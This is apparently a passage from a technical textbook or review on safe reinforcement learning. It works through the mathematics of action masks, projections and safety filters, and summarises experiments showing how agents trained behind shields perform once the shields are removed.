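Q-learning and Sarsa choose actions by comparing estimated values, whereas the network in a policy-gradient method outputs the choice directly. For each action $a$ in state $s$, it computes a score $z_a(s)$, usually called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$, as it did with values in the earlier cliff example. The agent samples an action, and the learner computes the advantage $A$, which is the result minus the average result from that state. After the agent takes action $a$, the score of each action $b$ changes in proportion to $A\,(\mathbb{1}\{b=a\}-\pi(b\mid s))$, where the indicator is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest. An above-average result therefore raises the score of the action taken and lowers all the others, and a below-average result does the reverse.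 Every update thus changes the scores even of actions the agent didn't try, unless they are masked.

### The score behind the mask

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studies masks in games, where most blocked actions are moves the rules don't allow, but the mathematics is the same for a mask that blocks unsafe actions. Just before the softmax, the program replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, so that the action's probability is practically zero. The network still computes the original score, but nothing afterwards depends on it, so the gradient with respect to that score is zero.

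In their example, the agent chooses among four actions, each with a score of 1, and gets a reward of 1 whichever action it takes. Suppose it takes the first. Without a mask, the gradient for the four scores is $(0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25)$. If a mask blocks the third action, the gradient becomes $(0.67, -0.33, 0, -0.33)$, so the third score doesn't change, however many times the agent visits the state.

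Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Masking is therefore a sound way to train an agent that will keep its mask, but the proof doesn't cover the agent's policy without the mask.

Suppose a robot at a cliff edge can turn left, turn right or drive forward, and a mask blocks driving forward. The scores start at 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Turning left works out best, so training moves the scores to 3, 0 and 1. With the mask on, the robot turns left 95 per cent of the time, turns right 5 per cent of the time and never drives forward. With the mask off, the probability of driving forward is

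$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{3}+e^{0}+e^{1}}\approx 11\%.$$

A robot that makes 20 such choices has a 91 per cent chance of driving forward at least once. If the forward score had started at 4, training would have been the same, but lifting the mask would have given a 72 per cent chance of driving forward on each choice. The outcome depends on a starting number that training never corrected, as it did with the untested guess in the value-learning cliff example.

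The 11 per cent also depends on how far apart the permitted actions' scores are. If longer training had moved those scores to 8 and −5, the robot would drive forward about once in 1,100 choices. If both turns were equally good and their scores had stayed at 1.5, it would drive forward 23 per cent of the time. A masked policy may therefore look safe in states where one permitted action is clearly best but fail in states where the permitted actions are about equally good.

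Some programs sample from the masked probabilities but calculate the gradient from the unmasked ones, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. This does change the blocked action's score. In their four-action example, the score falls by 0.25 times the step size whenever a permitted action earns the reward of 1. But the direction of the change depends only on how well the permitted actions do. If they do worse than the learner predicted, the blocked action's score rises, and if the learner's predictions are accurate, the rises and falls cancel out on average. On the largest map in their strategy game, naive masking took 49 per cent of the training budget to solve the task, against 18 per cent for the standard version. The agents they tested did worse without their masks than with them.

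### Weights shared between states

So far each state has had its own scores. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so a score can change in a state where the mask blocks the action. The simplest model of this writes the score as

$$z_a(s)=\phi(s)\cdot w_a,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features that the network computes from the state and $w_a$ is a list of weights for action $a$. At the cliff edge, the mask prevents any update to the weights for driving forward. On open ground the robot may drive forward freely, and whatever it learns there changes the same weights.

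Suppose the two states have unit-length feature vectors with an overlap $\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s')$ of 0.8. If driving forward is rewarded on open ground and training there raises its score by 2, its score at the cliff edge rises by 1.6. If the other scores stay at 3 and 0, the chance of driving off the unmasked edge rises from 11 to 39 per cent. If open ground is muddy and training there lowers the forward score by 2, the chance falls to 2.5 per cent. Both changes come only from training on open ground, so they don't reflect the danger of the cliff.

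Even if the mask blocks an action in every state, its score still changes during training. The action's weights $w_a$ receive no updates, but the score also depends on the features $\phi(s)$, which change as the network learns about other actions.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) compared these features in trained networks between states where a given action was valid, meaning both possible and safe, and states where it wasn't. In agents trained with a mask, the correlation between the two sets of features stayed between about 0.8 and 1. The mask already separates the two kinds of state, so training does not push the network to represent them differently. What a masked agent learns about an action where it is allowed will therefore probably affect the action's score where it is forbidden.

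### When avoidance spreads too far

Training without a mask creates the opposite problem, which Zabounidis and colleagues call valid action suppression. In their example, an agent must walk along a corridor to a staircase and then descend. The "descend" action does nothing in the corridor except waste a turn, so training lowers its score there. Because the network uses the same weights in both places, the action's score also falls at the staircase before the agent reaches it. When the agent arrives, it hardly ever tries the action it needs.

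Their theorem has two main conditions. At every state the agent visits, the invalid action must be worse than the best valid one. The features of the unvisited state $s^*$ must also overlap with those of the visited states, weighted by how strongly each one pushes the action's score down. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for all $n$ actions, then after $T$ updates

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

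where $K_T$ is the total amount by which the updates have lowered the action's score at $s^*$. The proof uses the fact that the changes to all the scores in a state add up to zero. Given that, the denominator of the softmax can't fall below its starting level, so lowering one score by $K_T$ must cut that action's probability by a factor of at least $e^{K_T}$.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, which is stronger than the bound implies. Each update is proportional to the probability that the action still has in the visited states, so as the action becomes rare, the updates shrink and $K_T$ grows more slowly. The decline can still be severe. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames. Craftax doesn't penalise invalid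 actions, so the wasted turns were enough to cause the decline.

A common safeguard is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. The theorem shows that the bonus keeps the probability at or above $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this lower bound is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to offer any protection.

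The agents did recover, but slowly. Descending stayed below 1 per cent for more than 100 million frames, until they had visited enough staircases to relearn its value. By the end of training, suppression had reduced their performance comparatively little, with the largest unmasked network scoring 43.9, against 45.6 with a mask.

An agent's learned avoidance of a hazard carries over to similar situations, which is both useful and harmful. A robot that has fallen off several cliffs will have a low score for driving forward at a new cliff with similar features, as a lasting safe disposition requires, but it may also refuse to cross a narrow bridge. A masked robot has no such avoidance to carry over to the cliff or the bridge.

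Zabounidis and colleagues propose training the network to predict which actions are valid while the mask is on. This reduces the correlation between valid and invalid states to about 0.4, and the predictions can replace the mask after training. In Craftax, the largest network scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one. The network can recognise where an action is forbidden, but the policy's score for that action still gets no direct gradient there. If someone switched off the predicted mask as well, the problem would return.

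They also report that the scores of agents trained with a mask alone fell to −0.9 without the true mask. An agent in Craftax would get that score by losing nine health points and achieving nothing. However, they list the result under predicted masks, and these agents had not been trained to predict which actions were valid. If the mask came from an untrained predictor, it may have blocked useful actions more or less arbitrarily, so the drop isn't clear evidence of what the policies would do with no mask.

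### Action aliasing

Suppose projection limits a robot's acceleration to 1. Proposals of 1.2 and 5 both become 1, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and it is why the critic went flat in the drone example. The agent can't learn from the reward to propose 1.2 instead of 5, or 1 instead of 1.2. Without the projection, an agent that proposes 1.2 would slightly exceed the limit, while one that proposes 5 would accelerate at five times the limit.

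With several controls, aliasing affects only some directions. Suppose acceleration and steering each have a limit of 1. Proposals of (5, 0.2) and (5, 0.6) become (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.6), so the agent can still learn to steer. Projection discards more information at a corner of the safe set, where (1.2, 3) and (5, 5) both become (1, 1).

A policy that adds random noise to its proposals may even learn to propose actions above the limit. Suppose it aims for 1.2, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reward rises with acceleration up to the limit of 1. About 34 per cent of its proposals fall below 1, and the robot executes these unchanged and earns less. Projection changes the rest to exactly 1. The update therefore favours higher proposals and moves the aim further above the limit. With an aim of 5, practically every proposal becomes 1, so the reward no longer pushes the aim up or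 down. This policy would get the best possible return under projection, with no penalty for proposing actions far above the limit.

### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

A designer can treat projection as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the critic evaluates the proposed action and has to learn the effect of projection from experience. In the second, the critic evaluates the executed action, and the learner calculates how that action would change if the proposed action changed. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way.

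Both versions suffer from aliasing, because different proposals can lead to the same executed action. If the projection is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives those proposals the same value, so its gradient is zero. If the projection is part of the policy, changing the proposal from 5 to 4.9 leaves the executed action at 1, so the gradient through the projection is zero. In the first case, errors in the critic may produce a gradient that updates the policy again. In the second, the gradient through the projection is exactly zero regardless of the critic's errors.

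Advantage actor-critic, an algorithm that samples its actions and estimates only the values of states, makes identical updates from the same starting point whether the projection is in the environment or in the policy. Markgraf and colleagues found a difference with TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action in each state. On a simulated quadrotor, TD3 averaged a return of −49 with the projection in the environment and −66 with it in the policy. It also did better with the projection in the environment on a navigation task and a building's energy system, and slightly worse on a pendulum.

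They tested three remedies, each of which makes the size of the correction matter:

- A reward penalty, for projection in the environment, is the squared-distance penalty from the previous section, with weight $w$.
- A per-sample loss, for projection in the policy, adds the same distance to the policy's training objective. It considers only the current step and can bring a proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further inside.
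- A penalty critic, also for projection in the policy, estimates the total of future penalties. It can move proposals into the interior of the safe set, where later corrections are less likely.

The table gives their results for the reward penalty with TD3, as averages per episode over seven training runs.

| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, $w=0.5$ | Interventions, $w=2$ | Return, no penalty | Return, $w=2$ |
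|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194 | 64 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Energy system | 17.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |
| Navigation | 84 | 80 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |

The pendulum needed almost no interventions even without a penalty. Its task is to balance upright, which is also the safest position, so the reward already favoured safe proposals. The penalty helped most clearly on the quadrotor, where it cut interventions by three quarters and improved the return. On the energy system, it eliminated interventions but lowered the return somewhat.

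The navigation task always places an obstacle between the robot and its goal, so the best safe route runs close to danger. In this task, a heavy penalty lowered the return and increased interventions. With advantage actor-critic, a penalty weight of 1 raised interventions from 57 to 100 per episode. A larger penalty therefore doesn't reliably produce safer proposals, particularly when the task rewards the agent for getting close to the limit.

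Remedies for projection in the policy can improve the return while the agent still proposes almost as many unsafe actions. On the quadrotor, the per-sample loss with a weight of 2 improved the return from −66 to −49, but interventions fell only from 200 to 193. The penalty critic reached −44 with 135 interventions. On each of the four tasks, at least one of these two remedies matched or beat the reward penalty on return, but with 3 to 12 times the computing time.

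Markgraf and colleagues didn't test any of these policies with the projection off, so even for the agents that needed no corrections, we know only that they proposed safe actions in the states they visited.

### The separation theorem

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter which overrides the agent need not hold back its performance, as control engineers have worried it would. A task policy can train with no information about the filter, and its filtered behaviour can still approach the best return that any completely safe policy could achieve.

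The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which is defined using the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. This set is the counterpart of the winning region in a shield's game. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the set. A perfect filter $f(s,a)$ always outputs a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged. Training must start inside the set, rewards must be bounded, and the environment, rewards and filter must not change over time. The learning algorithm must also meet its usual convergence requirements, such as enough exploration, in the filtered environment.

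The core of the proof is short. For any estimate $V$ of the values of states,

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big\{r(s,f(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,f(s,a)\big]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

The left side is the best the agent can do by proposing any action and letting the filter correct it, and the right side is the best it can do by choosing among safe actions. They are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. This holds at every step, so the two problems have the same optimal values, and a policy that is nearly optimal with the filter is nearly as good as the best safe policy.

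Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that either drove to a goal among pillars or circled at speed inside a wall. A perfect filter is hard to compute for a car with 40 or more sensor readings, so they trained a fallback controller and built approximate filters around it. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback controller, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. Across five runs of each task, the car had no violations during training, and its final return matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter.

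One of those unfiltered agents was trained with the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, and each violation ended its episode. Its violations were frequent at first but became rarer as it learned. Since nothing was correcting its actions, its policy must have been getting safer. The filtered car could have no violations however often its policy proposed unsafe actions, because the filter corrected them.

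In the theorem, the return depends on the proposal $a$ only through the executed action $f(s,a)$, so an optimal policy remains optimal if its proposals change in any way that leaves the executed actions the same. Suppose an agent passes through ten states, each with one best safe action and three unsafe actions that the filter replaces with the safe one. The agent gets the same return whichever of the four it proposes in each state, so there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, equally good combinations of proposals. Only one of them is safe in all ten states without the filter, and training for filtered return gives no reason to prefer it. Oh and colleagues recommend keeping the same filter on after training, and their guarantee applies only if it stays on.

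The choice of substitute can narrow this freedom. A perfect filter may replace an unsafe action with any safe one, and the proof holds whichever it uses. If the car's filter brakes to a halt when the policy proposes a dangerous turn, the car loses time, and an optimal policy will propose a safe turn instead whenever that earns more reward. A substitute that earns less reward than another safe action therefore gives the agent some incentive to avoid being overridden, much as an intervention penalty does. A filter that always substitutes the best safe action removes that incentive.

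## Experiments that remove the shield in games and grid worlds

In theory, a policy trained behind a shield may keep proposing the actions the shield blocks, and penalties or a few real accidents should reduce this. This is easy to test in games and grid worlds, because a crash does no harm and a policy can play thousands of rounds with the shield off. Three groups of researchers have done so, and their results seem to conflict. In a version of the computer game Snake, agents trained behind a shield did worse without it than agents that never had one, but in a set of grid worlds, the agents trained behind a shield did better.

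### Two-player Snake

The Snake experiment comes from *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022). Two snakes move through a maze of corridors. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour before its rival finishes, or by cutting the rival off. Each snake chooses a direction only at crossings, so the shield has time to calculate while the snake travels down a corridor. For each exit from the next crossing, the shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision over the next 15 steps, given the routes the rival might take. It blocks the exits that are too risky but always leaves at least one open.

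The first agent was a simple Q-learner whose only input was the distance to the next apple. With its shield on, it won 96 games out of 100, against 54 for an agent trained without one. Its input held no information about the rival, so it could not have learned to avoid collisions, and all of its safety came from the shield.

The main experiments used deep Q-learning, with a network that received the map and the positions of both snakes and the apples. Könighofer and colleagues trained two agents with different rewards. The cautious agent earned 30 for an apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, lost 100 for a defeat or a tie, and got nothing for cutting off its rival. The risk-taking agent earned only 10 for an apple but 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. Its rewards encouraged risk because a snake has to get close to its rival to cut it off.

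They trained each agent in four ways, for 270,000 steps each time. The first version had no shield. The second had a strict shield, which blocked exits with a collision risk above 1 per cent. The third added a penalty of 100 for each blocked action to the strict shield. The fourth kept the penalty but used a permissive shield, which blocked an exit only when the risk was above 50 per cent. Whenever a penalised agent reached a crossing with blocked exits, the learner recorded −100 for each one, whether or not the agent had proposed taking it.

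During training, all the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one. But every 10,000 steps, Könighofer and colleagues paused training and tested the current policy in 1,000 games with the shield off, and in these games the order was reversed. The cautious agent crashed least when it had trained without a shield. Of its three shielded versions, the one trained with a strict shield and a penalty crashed noticeably less than the other two, which largely failed to learn to avoid collisions. Unshielded training had an even larger advantage for the risk-taking agent. The table gives the risk-taking agent's results at the end of training, with 1,000 games for each entry.

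| How the agent trained | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield off | Average reward, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Strict shield, penalty of 100 | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Permissive shield, penalty of 100 | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

With a strict shield on, no snake lost through a collision, and the four policies won between 906 and 925 games, a spread small enough that chance could explain it. Tests run only with the shield on would have made the policies look equally good. With the shield off, the agent trained without a shield won 43 fewer games, and the agent trained with the plain strict shield won 208 fewer. The policies did not learn during the test games, so this is dependence in the sense defined earlier.

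The dependence was partial, since a policy that still wins 698 of 1,000 games has learned a good deal about playing Snake without help. Adding a penalty closed some of the gap to the unshielded agent, recovering 78 of the 172 missing wins with the strict shield and 43 with the permissive one. That 35-win difference is a little under two standard errors, so the final table is weak evidence that agents learn more from strict shields than from permissive ones, though the cautious agent's results point the same way. Könighofer and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, and that variation could be larger than the effect of chance in the games.

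### Why a penalty of 100 was not enough

A blocked exit carried the same penalty as losing the game. The problem here therefore can't only be the one in the earlier cliff-edge calculation, where small penalties left a softmax policy with too small a gap between safe and unsafe actions.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield's penalty is hard to learn from because of its timing. An unshielded agent loses 100 when it makes the move that ends in a crash, whereas the shield penalises an earlier choice that could lead to a crash several steps later. The network then has to learn to distinguish the penalised exit from others that look much the same while the danger is still some distance away.

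The size of the penalty also has little to do with the risk. Under the strict shield, an exit with a 2 per cent chance of a collision carries a penalty of 100, the same as certain defeat, while an exit with a 0.9 per cent chance carries none. The network therefore has to learn a sudden drop in value at a boundary that depends on the rival's exact position. If it places the boundary slightly wrong, the policy will propose some blocked exits.

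What happens after such a mistake may matter more. A strict shield keeps the snake out of most positions where a crash is close, so the learner gets little practice escaping from them. With the shield off, one bad choice at a crossing can put the snake in one of those positions. The network has learned something from the penalty about entering them, but the penalty has given it no examples of what to do once there, whereas an unshielded agent has been in them many times.

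Some of the losses without the shield may also come from a strategy that was good only while the shield was on. Könighofer and colleagues observed that all three shielded versions of the risk-taking agent concentrated on cutting off the rival instead of eating apples at a safe distance. A shield makes this strategy less risky by preventing the crashes that getting close would otherwise cause. The same effect leads empirical Sarsa to walk along the cliff edge once a shield blocks every fall. With the shield removed, a snake that kept trying to cut off its rival would crash more often than the unshielded agent, even if it were equally skilled at dodging. The number of wins is therefore not enough to tell whether the losses come from this strategy or from weaker dodging.

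Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield should keep using it. They also recommend adding a shield to unshielded agents, because the best unshielded policy failed to win 130 of 1,000 games and did better with a shield.

### Six tasks with hidden information

Carr, Junges and colleagues are more optimistic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). They treat the shield as a way to start an agent's learning. They claim that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting", and that a designer can therefore eventually switch off an overly conservative shield.

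The experiments used six grid worlds in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. In one, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In another, the agent must escape a maze of traps without knowing where it started or exactly how far each move takes it. In two others, it must reach a goal past other robots, and in a fifth, it must catch a robot before it leaves. In the last, the agent must collect a valuable rock and avoid a dangerous one that looks the same until the agent examines it.

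The shield is an action mask that relies on a state estimator, which lists every state the agent could be in given its past observations and actions. In the removal experiments, the agent also received this list as an input, both before and after the shield was removed. Removing the shield therefore stopped the blocking of actions without depriving the agent of information, as a fair test requires.

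The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that updates the policy after complete episodes. In two of the four conditions, Carr and colleagues removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes, either all at once or gradually. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks.

| Condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
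|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3153 | 1023 |
| Permanent shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues label these figures as violations per episode, but they also state that an agent can commit at most one violation in an episode, so the label can't be right. Most likely, the first column gives totals over the 5,000 training episodes, which would mean that the unshielded agent committed a violation in 63 per cent of them. They don't specify how many episodes the second column covers, so it is safer to compare the figures within that column than to turn them into rates.

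In that comparison, starting with a shield halved the violations after learning, even when the shield was removed suddenly, and removing it gradually cut them by a factor of about 200. These results are impressive for a training method, but neither comes from testing a frozen policy without its shield, because the agents kept learning after the shield was gone and the second column gives their violations at the end of that learning.

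The first column shows more about what the agent learned under the shield. A mask allows no violations, so all 1867 in the sudden condition must have come in the 4,000 episodes after its removal. If the figures are totals, the agent committed a violation in 47 per cent of those episodes. The unshielded agent did worse, but its 5,000 episodes include its earliest attempts, and an agent that had learned to avoid danger in its first 1,000 episodes would have committed far fewer violations. The figures are averages over six tasks, so the agent may have been safe in one or two of them as soon as the mask was removed. Even so, the result is closer to that of the Snake experiment than the word "safe" suggests, and Carr and colleagues expected an agent to rely too heavily on a shield that disappears suddenly.

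### Fading the shield out

In the gradual condition, the shield applies with probability $p$, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at a rate $\alpha$. Whenever the shield does not apply, the agent can take a forbidden action and experience the result. The agent gets no such evidence under masking, because a masked action's score gets no direct gradient. The first unmasked violation lowers that score while the shield still prevents most others.

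A rough calculation shows why this could be gentler than sudden removal. Suppose a policy fresh from masked training takes a forbidden action on 5 per cent of unshielded steps, and an episode lasts 40 steps. With no shield, only 13 per cent of episodes finish without a violation. If the shield applies on a random 90 per cent of steps, 82 per cent do. The agent then still reaches its goal in most episodes and can correct its few mistakes one at a time. After sudden removal, most episodes fail, and the agent has to relearn much of the task from the few that succeed.

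The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from learning of this kind. The 27 violations during training include the period when the shield was still preventing some, so fading the shield slowly would keep the count low even if the policy had learned little. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence, provided that $p$ had reached 0 by then. The agent's reward closely matched that of the permanently shielded agent, so it did not become safe by standing still.

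The agents also had a small number of real violations to learn from, so the lasting avoidance did not come from blocking alone. Similarly, Orseau and Armstrong's theorem for value learners holds only if some interruptions fail. A designer who fades out a shield accepts some accidents in exchange for a policy that depends on it less.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes a schedule that phases the shield in instead of removing it. In one environment, the agent trains for 10 episodes with no shield, then has it on every third episode, then every other episode, and permanently after 30 episodes. The agent therefore encounters some harm before the shield stays on permanently. This design makes sense where early accidents are tolerable but later ones are not.

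### Removing a mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from agents in a simple real-time strategy game. The agent directs a worker to harvest resources and carry them back to base, earning a point for each harvest and each delivery. At every step it has to choose which cell of the map contains the unit it wants to command. Usually only two cells are valid choices, the one with its worker and the one with its base, and the mask blocks the rest. (It also restricts attack targets but not the other parts of an action, so even a masked agent can issue some useless commands.)

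They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes and averaged the results over four runs. Each game lasted at most 200 steps. The table compares scores with and without the mask and shows how often the unmasked agent selected an invalid unit.

| Map | Score with mask | Score, mask removed | Invalid selections per game, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|
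| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

Map size made no difference to the final score with the mask on, but with it off, the agents lost a sixth of their score on the smallest map and more than half on the two largest. They still did far better than chance: on the 24 × 24 map, the agent chose a valid cell about once in four attempts, compared with about once in 290 for random choice.

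The softmax explains both the competence and the decline. Suppose training leaves the score of the worker's cell 5 points above every other cell's. On a map of 16 cells, the unmasked policy picks that cell with probability $e^5/(e^5+15)$, or 91 per cent. On a map of 576 cells, the same lead gives $e^5/(e^5+575)$, or 21 per cent, because the tiny probabilities of hundreds of forbidden cells add up. So even if two policies learned the permitted task equally well, one trained with a mask that blocks one or two actions may perform well without it, while one trained with a mask that blocks almost every action can end up making mostly invalid choices.

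Longer training seems to help agents perform without the mask. With the mask on, agents solved the task after 9 per cent of training on the smallest map and 11 per cent on the next. With it removed, the same agents did not reach that standard until 76 and 94 per cent of training, and on the two larger maps they never did.

Huang and Ontañón also trained agents with no mask and a penalty for each invalid action. They report that the agents whose masks they removed did significantly better than these penalised agents. This is true on the three larger maps, where no penalised agent averaged more than 1 point. On the smallest map, however, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored a perfect 40, compared with 33.5 for the agents whose masks were removed. Agents trained with a penalty of 1 made practically no invalid selections on that map, but they also harvested nothing.

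An invalid selection in this game wastes a turn and harms nobody, so an agent can select the wrong cell 64 times in a game and still collect most of the resources. The experiment therefore measures how far task success depends on a mask. It provides less evidence about hazards, where a single forbidden action, such as stepping off a cliff, can end the episode.

### Why the studies differ

The timing of the tests explains much of the apparent conflict. Könighofer and colleagues tested policies that did not learn during the test games, and Huang and Ontañón likewise evaluated the policies that masked training had produced. Both found that the policies depended on the shield or mask. Carr and colleagues let their agents learn for thousands of episodes after the removal began, so they measured the combined result of shielded and unshielded training. Their agents could have depended heavily on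 the shield at episode 1,000 and lost that dependence by episode 5,000. Testing the frozen policy at the moment of removal would have settled this.

The comparison agents also differed in how well they could learn. In Snake, an unshielded agent saw the whole board, earned a reward for each apple and found out quickly when a move was fatal, so it became a good player. In the tasks with hidden information, the unshielded agent often failed to learn the task. In one of these tasks, a random policy reached the exit about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and 8 per cent with one. In the maze, an unshielded random policy hit a trap after about 12 steps, whereas a shielded one survived the roughly 47 steps it took to find the exit. The shield gave the agent its first experiences of success, and Carr and colleagues credit these for its better performance after the shield was removed. When the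 agent could observe everything, REINFORCE soon learned the best policy in all six tasks without a shield. The head start therefore seems to help mainly when rewards are rare and information is poor, and it might help little in an easier task.

A weak comparison agent can distort the violation count in either direction. In one of the tasks with patrolling robots, the unshielded agent learned to wait in a corner the robots couldn't reach. It lost 1 point per step and averaged −100, while the best policy earns 991. An agent that waits in that corner commits no violations, but it is not useful. In large action spaces, penalised agents can be weak because they suppress valid actions, an effect that Zabounidis and colleagues analysed. This makes a policy with its mask removed look better by comparison.

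The agents also differed in how much harm they had experienced before the final test. The strictly shielded snakes had rarely experienced collisions, and the masked harvesters had never experienced invalid selections. The agents in the gradual condition had a few real violations each and ended up with the fewest violations. Safety after removal did not always rise with the number of accidents, however. The permissive shield in Snake allowed exits with a collision risk of up to 50 per cent, so its agent presumably crashed more in training than the strictly shielded ones, but it won slightly fewer games without the shield than the agent with a strict shield and the same penalty.

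Telling the agent which actions are forbidden doesn't replace this experience. In the maze task, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the shield's action mask as an extra input, along with the list of possible states. It did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the raw observations. The mask identified the dangerous actions, but the agent still had to learn from the rewards to avoid them.

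### When the unshielded agent isn't safe either

Training without a shield can fail to produce a safe policy, even in a simulator, although the Snake results might suggest doing so. Two grid worlds in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* show why. Both come from MiniGridSafe, a collection of small environments with random hazards and hostile robots. The results are averages over five training runs with proximal policy optimisation.

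In the first, the agent walks past lava on slippery tiles, where it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding in the direction the tile tilts. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling in. The unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Occasional falls lower the average reward only slightly. If every episode ends at the goal or in the lava, a policy that falls in with probability $q$ averages $1-2q$, so one that falls in 5 per cent of the time still averages 0.9 out of a possible 1. Some of the falls may also have come from random exploration.

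In the second task, the one with an adversary, the unshielded agent never learned an effective way to evade capture. Its reward stayed low and the number of captures rose steadily, even though it lost a point for each capture. The experiments did not test the shielded agents with the shield switched off.

An agent that has learned the consequences of its actions may still take a risk when the reward favours an action the shield would forbid. Carr and colleagues describe an unshielded deep Q-learner that could have been in any of several cells of the maze. Moving south was good from most of them but led towards a trap from one. The agent valued moving south at 784, compared with 733 for the next best move. It moved south twice and hit the trap. In the rover task, with very short episodes, an unshielded agent risked running out of energy and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the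 shielded agent turned back to recharge and never arrived in time.

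## Experiments that remove the shield in continuous control

In continuous control, an agent chooses the size of an action, such as how hard a spacecraft fires its thrusters, so a monitor can adjust a command as well as replace it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on continuous control tasks, some with run time assurance (RTA) and some without. They then froze the policies and tested each one with the RTA on and off. They found that agents sometimes come to depend on the RTA, and the full results in their appendix help explain when.

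### How the agents trained

In the simplest of the three tasks, the agent applies torque to keep a pendulum upright. An episode ends after 200 steps, or earlier if the pendulum leans more than one radian (about 57 degrees) from vertical. The RTA enforces the same limit.

In the other two tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three, a small spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to dock. It succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres a second, and crashes if it arrives faster. The RTA's main job is to enforce a speed limit that tightens with distance. At $d$ metres, the limit in metres a second is roughly

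$$v \le 0.2 + 0.002\,d,$$

or about 0.46 at 125 metres.

Hamilton and colleagues used four kinds of RTA. Two are "simplex" shields, which are replacement shields that hand control to a backup controller when the agent's command would be unsafe. The other two are projection shields. Each type has an explicit version, which uses a formula for the safe states, and an implicit version, which simulates the backup controller to check that it could still keep the system safe. The pendulum experiments used only the implicit simplex version.

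There were five ways of training a docking agent:

- With no RTA and no safety penalty.
- With no RTA, but with a penalty whenever the agent actually broke a safety rule.
- With RTA alone. The learner recorded the proposed action and whatever followed from the executed one.
- With RTA and an intervention penalty.
- With RTA and a corrected action, so that the learner recorded the executed action in place of the proposal.

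They also describe a sixth, which they did not test. It would estimate what the blocked action would have done and add that estimate to the training data, which lacks this evidence when the shield is perfect.

Half the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is on-policy, and half with soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy. For each combination of task, algorithm, RTA and training method, Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents from different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. Each agent then attempted the task 100 times, so every success rate below comes from 1,000 episodes.

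### What happened when the RTA went off

The table gives the PPO results with the implicit simplex RTA. A violation is one time step spent breaking a safety rule.

| Task | Training | Success, RTA on | Success, RTA off | Violations per episode, RTA off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | RTA alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pendulum | RTA, intervention penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2D docking | No RTA | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
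| 2D docking | No RTA, violation penalty | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 2D docking | RTA alone | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| 2D docking | RTA, intervention penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
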